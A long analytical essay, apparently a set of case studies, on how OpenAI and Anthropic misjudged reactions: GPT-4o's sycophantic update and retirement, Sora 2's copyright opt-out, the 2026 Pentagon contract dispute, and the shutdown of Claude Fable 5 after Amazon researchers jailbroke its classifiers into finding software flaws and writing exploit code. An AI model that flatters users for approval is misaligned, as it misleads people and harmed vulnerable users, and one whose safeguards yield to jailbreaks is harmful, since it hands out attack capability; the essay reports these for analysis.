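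OpenAI concluded that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering reply does, 7.5 to 6.

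The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that users in the test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

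None of these tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022 and OpenAI had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also asked experienced staff to chat with each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on whether the managers overrode a specific, accurate warning or a vague one, but in both, the managers knew of the testers' doubts and trusted the A/B test instead.

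OpenAI launched the update because it believed users would like it, so the decision was a misjudgment rather than a calculated risk. On launch day, Sam Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

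In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation thin, but he compared the longer one, published on May 2, to a good engineering report on an outage (Willison 2025). The longer explanation is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI admitted in it that it had overruled its own testers, when it could have blamed the training alone.

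### What a thumbs-up leaves out

OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked an answer and came back. It could not easily detect that they would dislike being flattered all the time. A flattering reply to a sincere question is pleasant and may look like honest praise. Flattery becomes obvious over many replies, or when somebody tests the chatbot with a silly idea and posts the result. Users in the test had no reason to share and compare such examples, but the public did so within hours.

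Daily return is also an ambiguous measure, because people return both to products that help them and to products they depend on. OpenAI had evidence of this from its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As MIT Media Lab cautioned, this correlation does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

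OpenAI's reversal answered the complaints, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic; Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. Many of the people most at risk probably liked the flattery and were therefore unlikely to complain, so a company that waits for an outcry will miss harms of this kind.

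Nick Turley, who oversaw the update as head of ChatGPT, had worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart and was not one of OpenAI's AI researchers. In 2023 he began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. He recalled that this was controversial, because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. OpenAI's reliance on return visits came more from the habits of consumer internet companies than from those of scientists.

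### Taking GPT-4o away

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and scored better on most tests. The same day, without notice, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for everyone except customers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. Turley told The Verge that the aim was simplicity, not saving money. He said users had consistently asked OpenAI to choose the right model for them, and the vast majority only ever used the default (Heath, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

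Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One person wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that others had lost a routine they relied on at work. Some of the anger was about a fault in the software that decides how much computing each question needs. It had broken on launch day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

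Altman made that admission in an August 8 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, and in the same post he promised that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could keep GPT-4o. By August 12, OpenAI had restored the model for all paying customers, but not for free users.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman's most direct admission, that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. At a dinner with reporters a week after GPT-5's launch, he said the company had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy to get a better model. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* adds that OpenAI had not considered some users' emotional relationships with GPT-4o. Altman said he had "not an ounce of that" when asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself.

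He seems to have contradicted himself about those relationships. Futurism quotes him as saying that OpenAI had known about people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT. He said hundreds of millions of others had simply got used to its supportive manner. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI had studied attachment as a danger to users' health without asking what attached users would do when they lost the model.

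OpenAI's history supports this reading. In 2020 its researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. OpenAI staff then debated whether such products were safe. The episode also showed that restricting access to a companion can distress users, but Turley and Altman do not seem to have applied that lesson to GPT-4o.

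The April protest may have misled them further. Users had complained that GPT-4o was sycophantic, and Turley says in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* (Heath) that he thought GPT-5 had dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o, "even vibes-wise". Most of the people who mocked the flattery in April were probably not the people who missed it in August. Turley said the comments had shown him "just how polarized users can be".

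### Why the usage data hid the objection

GPT-4o had been the default model, so a person who talked to it every night and wanted no other had no reason to open the model menu. OpenAI could see that most people kept the default, but it could not tell from this data whether they had any attachment to it.

The anger did not show in usage or revenue after the launch either. Turley reported that ChatGPT was growing well, and Altman said that revenue from developers had roughly doubled within 48 hours. A few thousand people desperate to get a model back barely change a total of 700 million weekly users, and many of them probably kept using ChatGPT while they protested, as Facebook's members had in 2006.

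Turley recognized this limitation. When Heath asked whether the backlash had hurt usage, he said the indicators were positive, but that a company also has to spend time where its most enthusiastic users gather, since "the data might not actually show their sentiment adequately". Heath then asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if the numbers were good. Turley, whose team had in April made a short-term decision based on metrics, replied that such decisions usually ruin a product, and that a great product has to serve both average users and the most enthusiastic ones.

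In Stratechery's October *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said he cared more about data, but that when anecdotes and data disagree the anecdotes are "very often right". This is a sensible rule, but a company still has to decide which anecdotes to believe, since the complaints in April favored a less warm chatbot and those in August a warmer one.

The pressure to raise usage continued. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

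### The final retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The company said it had given newer models GPT-4o's warmth, but conceded that losing the old model would "feel frustrating for some users". Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold.

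The 0.1 percent figure understated how many people might have wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Even 0.1 percent was a lot of people. Fortune estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries had written of hundreds of millions of users.

In February, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, said in advance that some people would object, and removed the model on schedule. The August removal had been a misjudgment, but this time OpenAI knew a protest was coming, perhaps a similar one, and took the risk deliberately. It also kept Turley's promise to warn people, though Platformer had argued in August that users deserved at least several months' notice.

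### Sora 2 and the opt-out rule

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app that let people make short videos from a written description and watch other people's. The model could draw well-known cartoon characters, and OpenAI allowed this unless the owners objected. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) reports that the company would not accept a blanket objection, so owners had to fill in a form to block particular characters. A studio with hundreds of characters therefore had many forms to fill in.

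Some of the first videos people made with Sora 2 used characters in ways the copyright owners might object to. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler and Pikachu stealing from a drugstore.

In *Sora update #1* on October 3, Altman retreated, promising owners "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for real people's faces, and a share of future revenue. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, said publicly on October 6 that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility", meaning OpenAI's. That statement came too late to have caused the change, though studios may have complained privately.

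Asked on October 6 why the policy had changed, Altman said there had been a "theory of what it was going to feel like to people", but that people responded differently once they saw the videos. He added that video felt more different from still images than people had expected. Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, took this to mean that Altman had not foreseen the outcry.

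OpenAI had some basis for the theory. In March, ChatGPT users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. That caused an uproar too, but ChatGPT kept its image generator. However, copyright protects characters such as SpongeBob, not drawing styles. Altman told Stratechery that rights holders wanted stricter rules for video because it feels more real. Although that may be true, this legal difference was clear before anyone had watched a Sora video.

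### Whose face is it?

OpenAI had been more careful with real people than with fictional characters. Users could record a "cameo" of themselves and decide who could put them in videos, and the app was supposed to refuse requests for anyone who had not agreed. Altman had expected people either to share their cameos publicly or to keep them private. Many were instead willing to let strangers use their faces, but not to make them say offensive things. Within a week OpenAI let users add written conditions, such as a ban on political videos. Owners of characters asked for similar controls. In both cases OpenAI had offered a yes-or-no choice to people whose consent depended on what the video showed, and it could not have learned this by counting how many said yes.

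A studio may own a film character while the actor who played it has a separate interest in his or her own face, so the studio's permission does not cover the actor's likeness. The talent agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, whatever the owners of their characters decided, according to a memo quoted in No Film School's *Hollywood Fights Back Against Sora 2*.

Some agents also accused OpenAI of bad faith. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, citing The Hollywood Reporter, says that before the launch Altman reportedly told some agencies that their clients would have to opt in and told others that their clients would have to opt out. The agents called this "purposely misleading" and "very calculated". They were negotiating for their clients and had reason to be angry, so the allegation shows how badly the talks went but doesn't prove that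 OpenAI intended to mislead anyone.

### Was Sora a calculated risk?

OpenAI very likely knew it would provoke the studios. In the week before the launch, it had been telling studios and agencies about the opt-out rule, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Studios had already turned down partnerships over Sora in February, citing concerns about their data and a union backlash, according to Steinberg's *OpenAI can’t afford to ignore Hollywood’s warning* (April 2025). The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told CNBC that the company was opening itself up to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". OpenAI's own lawyers almost certainly saw that risk, since the company was already defending several copyright lawsuits and employed about 90 lawyers, some of whom worked inside its product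 teams.

Critics saw a pattern in OpenAI's decisions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI and copyright, listed the Ghibli pictures, Sora and a 2024 ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, each of which caused an uproar and drew a lot of publicity. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have been testing whether people would come to accept infringement.

Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, denied that the launch was a publicity stunt and said he would have gone about a stunt differently, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). He described a deliberative process in which OpenAI consulted rights holders before and after the release. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before launch. These statements rebut the charge of carelessness, but they make it harder to believe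 that the objection surprised OpenAI. A company facing copyright suits also has a motive to deny that it expected infringement.

Altman did seem to misjudge the size of the reaction. He said OpenAI had thought it could slow the app's growth and had failed, much as ChatGPT's popularity had surprised the company in 2022. The rule might have caused only a quiet dispute with lawyers if the app had stayed small, but it was the most popular free app in Apple's store and full of Nazi cartoons. OpenAI most likely expected studios to object, accepted that, and underestimated how quickly and publicly the dispute would grow. No internal forecast is public, so this explanation rests on what executives said afterward and on how quickly the company retreated. The retreat also fits a plan to start with a loose rule and tighten it on demand.

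Altman's view of the studios came from a poor sample. He told Stratechery that far more rights holders had contacted him to say Sora would be good for them than to say they didn't want it, and admitted that the sample was biased. Owners who want a deal write to the chief executive, but those who want to sue may go straight to their lawyers. The company's other measures, such as counts of downloads and videos, covered only users. Studios were not using the app, so these measures could not have shown their objections. More than 30 percent of active users were making videos in the first days, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the main lesson of the launch so far was that the company needed more computing power.

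### The end of the app

Those measures did not reliably predict whether users would stay with Sora either. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but people had mostly downloaded it out of curiosity, and by January 2026 downloads had fallen by 45 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sora's users had fallen from about one million to about 500,000 and that the app was costing roughly a million dollars a day.

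OpenAI announced on March 24 that it would close Sora, saying that demand for computing was growing and that the team would turn to research for robotics. The Journal also mentions copyright trouble and employees' fear that low-quality videos would damage the brand, but it gives more weight to competition from Anthropic, which pushed OpenAI to use its computing power for coding and business products. The backlash was therefore at most a minor cause of Sora's failure.

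In October 2025, Altman predicted that within a year, rights holders would be complaining that OpenAI did not put their characters in enough videos. He was partly right about the studios. Disney opted out of Sora at launch, but later agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed along with the app, before any money had changed hands. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the app was scheduled to close on April 26, 2026, and developers were to lose access to the model on September 24.

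## OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon, February and March 2026

Two weeks after it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI signed a contract with the American military and faced another revolt by users. Anthropic, a competitor, had refused the military's terms the day before, and the government had announced Anthropic's punishment hours before OpenAI signed. Sam Altman admitted within days that OpenAI had handled its contract badly. Anthropic made no such admission, so the evidence of what it expected comes mainly from its emails, its public statements and two conflicting court rulings.

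### What Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usage policy to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

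That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture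 of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore did not meet his objection to surveillance.

Hegseth cared more about who would decide. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic's restrictions did not give it a practical veto, because the company could not see or block the military's requests to Claude and could only rely on the contract.

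### From the ultimatum to the designation

At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

| Date | Event |
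|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out |
| About an hour later | Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
| That night | OpenAI announces its own contract for classified work |
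| March 2 | Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, writes a memo justifying the designation |
| March 4 | Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here", and Anthropic receives the formal designation |

Congress created the power to exclude a "supply chain risk" in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". CTV News reported that the government had never before publicly given the label to an American company.

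### OpenAI's contract

Earlier that week, Altman had said he supported Anthropic's position. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tried to protect its limits in other ways. The contract cited specific laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers, not on devices that could guide a weapon, and would screen requests with its own classifiers. OpenAI employees with security clearances would also be involved.

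This arrangement arguably gave OpenAI more practical control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had ever had. The Pentagon accepted it but rejected Anthropic's limits, which suggests that it objected less to a supplier having technical control than to a supplier refusing a military use in writing and in public.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported doubts about how much protection the contract offered. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever it wants. He thought the language on surveillance was firmer, but said nobody could judge it without the full contract. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract.

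### Uninstalls and dissent

Critics started a campaign urging people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. According to Computing's *OpenAI scrambles to limit damage from US military deal*, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app jumped 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, compared with a usual rate of about 9 percent, presumably the normal day-to-day change. TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'* (2026) attributes the figure to the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, via TechCrunch.

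A 295 percent rise means almost four times as many uninstalls, not "nearly three times" as TechRadar put it. Neither report gives the number of people who deleted the app. If 10,000 Americans had deleted it on an ordinary day, 39,500 would have done so that Saturday, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The figure does not count cancelled subscriptions, and some people may have left for other reasons. TechRadar found Reddit users complaining that ChatGPT's answers had got worse, and noted the recent anger over GPT-4o. Still, the jump came the day after the announcement, so the contract was probably its main cause.

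Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's store. OpenAI did not announce its contract until late Friday, so much of that day's rise must have come from sympathy for Anthropic or curiosity rather than anger at OpenAI.

Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. One of them, the safety researcher Leo Gao, wrote that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, posted that the contract had not been worth signing, and his post got almost half a million views, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

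On Saturday night Altman answered questions on X and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". On Monday he shared a memo to staff in which he wrote that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid something much worse, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The same day, OpenAI published two additions to its contract. One barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The other required a new agreement before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could use OpenAI's services. Over the weekend, Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, had told critics, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

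Bullock called the new wording significantly better on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Computing reported that many readers saw the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" as loopholes.

### What OpenAI had expected

Altman's admission shows that OpenAI misjudged the reaction, but he regretted only the haste and appearance of the deal. He wrote that such complex issues "demand clear communication", as if critics had mainly misunderstood. But the objection to bought data was about the contract's terms, and OpenAI responded by changing them.

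Altman also misjudged his critics. According to Kahn, he was surprised that so many of them seemed to trust unelected technology executives over a government accountable to voters. They may have had little faith in executives but distrusted this government, which had just called a company "Leftwing nut jobs" for disagreeing with it.

OpenAI said it had signed partly to calm the conflict, and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and try to settle with Anthropic. Altman told his questioners that if this worked, "we will look like geniuses". He said this after the criticism had begun, so it is weak evidence of what he expected on Friday. The Pentagon finalized the designation of Anthropic on March 3 anyway. OpenAI was right that it could get a contract, but either it overestimated its influence or its executives said they wanted to calm the conflict because that sounded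 better than winning a rival's business.

OpenAI had political expertise. Mulligan had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army and understood the Pentagon's side of the argument very well. That experience may have been less useful for predicting how ChatGPT's users or OpenAI's researchers would react.

### Two courts disagree about the motive

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27, she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation made under the 2010 law (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

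Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

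The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the May hearing, where the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts a product can choose not to buy it.

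On September 25 the judges ruled 2 to 1 for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a model the military was already running. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would face this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

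The two courts can both be right about the designations, since the 2010 law applies to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system and the 2018 law is broader. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. The appeals judges held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it favored more regulation of AI. Lin had relied mainly on a different kind of speech, Anthropic's public criticism during the negotiations. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

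On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

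### What Anthropic had expected

Anthropic may have misread the government, accepted foreseeable consequences on principle, or faced retaliation that nobody could have predicted. Each explanation fits a different stage of the dispute.

In the early months, Anthropic seems to have misread how its words sounded to the Pentagon. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. In January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude. Anthropic later suggested that this was a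 misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael wrote that the question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. He gave these accounts while justifying a punishment, so he may have exaggerated his alarm.

Amodei also answered a question about authority partly with facts about technology. In an email on January 15, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Apple had similarly responded to a dispute about power by explaining how its system worked. The comparison is limited, because Amodei's objection to surveillance was openly political and he acknowledged that the military, not companies, makes military decisions. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the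 contract stuff", since any supplier would depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interpreted the contract's terms.

By February 26 Anthropic was taking a calculated risk. In his public refusal Amodei listed the threats, including the supply chain designation, and wrote that they "do not change our position". He published this the day before the punishment, which proves that he knew of the threat, though not that he fully believed it. He called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and he hoped the Pentagon would reconsider. He had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, which suggests that he saw losing the contract as the natural consequence of refusing.

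Nobody could reasonably have predicted the designation in fall 2025, when the Pentagon had just cleared Anthropic for secret work under the same restrictions. It became predictable after February 24, because Hegseth had described it to Amodei in person. The measures were foreseeable even though Lin found them illegal. Their illegality helps explain why a company might have discounted the threat, since lawyers normally assume that officials will stay within the law.

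In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and told customers that it could affect only their work on Pentagon contracts. Lin later agreed that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But that statement and Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (March 5, 2026) discussed only the 2010 law. The designation that has survived in court rests on the 2018 law, so Anthropic may not have foreseen its most lasting legal problem.

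The government's conduct made its intentions hard to read. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat in his memo, then wrote to Amodei two days later, on March 4, that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that officials were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time.

That day the press published a post Amodei had written to staff within hours of the designation. In it he blamed the Pentagon's hostility on Anthropic's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its limits. He also dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". On March 5 he apologized for the tone and said the post did not reflect his considered views. The government later cited the post in court.

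Anthropic won sympathy mainly from people who were not its largest customers. Chalk messages outside its offices praised the company, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they feared being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

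Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss cooperation on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity. According to news reports, the NSA had begun using it. Two months later, the government issued an order against two newer Claude models.

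## The shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

By spring 2026 the White House had begun to repair its relations with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in February. That improvement ended on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

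The evidence is weaker here than in the Pentagon dispute, where judges quoted both sides' emails. Most of what the public knows about the crucial conversations comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### One model under two names

In April Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected organizations received it, and they used it to secure their own systems in a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the general public. Both were the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) passed most questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

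A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behavior, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Outsiders it paid to look for one had found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

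The launch post is the best evidence of what Anthropic expected, because it predates the trouble. Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks and users to complain that the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Nothing in the post suggested that officials might treat a narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing the model. No internal forecast is public, so outsiders don't know whether anyone on Anthropic's policy staff had raised the possibility.

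### From Amazon's report to the order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Washington Post, reports that officials had started to distrust Anthropic before the launch. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

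Findings from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, triggered the shutdown. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) noted that an unnamed source had told Politico the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

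The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, in a letter to Amodei, to get a license before letting any foreign national in any country use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the letter. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

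### Two accounts of the same day

Officials and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that happened before the letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest version of both accounts.

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the release? | Officials had tried to delay it and Anthropic declined (unnamed official) | The government tested Fable and approved it (unnamed person close to the company) |
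| When did officials first object? | They spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn (unnamed official) | At 1 p.m. on Friday, in a call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details (unnamed source) |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (David Sacks, on the record) | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Was China the reason? | Partly, because officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos (unnamed source) | Officials did not raise this in the talks about the jailbreak (company spokesperson) |

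The claim about a delay has the weakest support. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the legal site Lawfare, attributed it to an official quoted by Axios. But Axios later revised its story, and in the revised version the official describes an attempt to get the model withdrawn on the Friday, three days after the launch.

Accounts of the approval Anthropic claims also differ. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the company claims "explicit approval". The source close to Anthropic in Axios' earlier story said only that the company had notified the government several times and that officials did not object. If officials only failed to object, Anthropic took their silence for consent, much as Cruise's staff had done when regulators asked no questions after a briefing. If they explicitly approved, Anthropic's expectation was sound and the officials later changed their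 minds.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, is the only official in the table who gave his account under his own name. He was relaying what others had told him, and introduced it as "what I believe to be true", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

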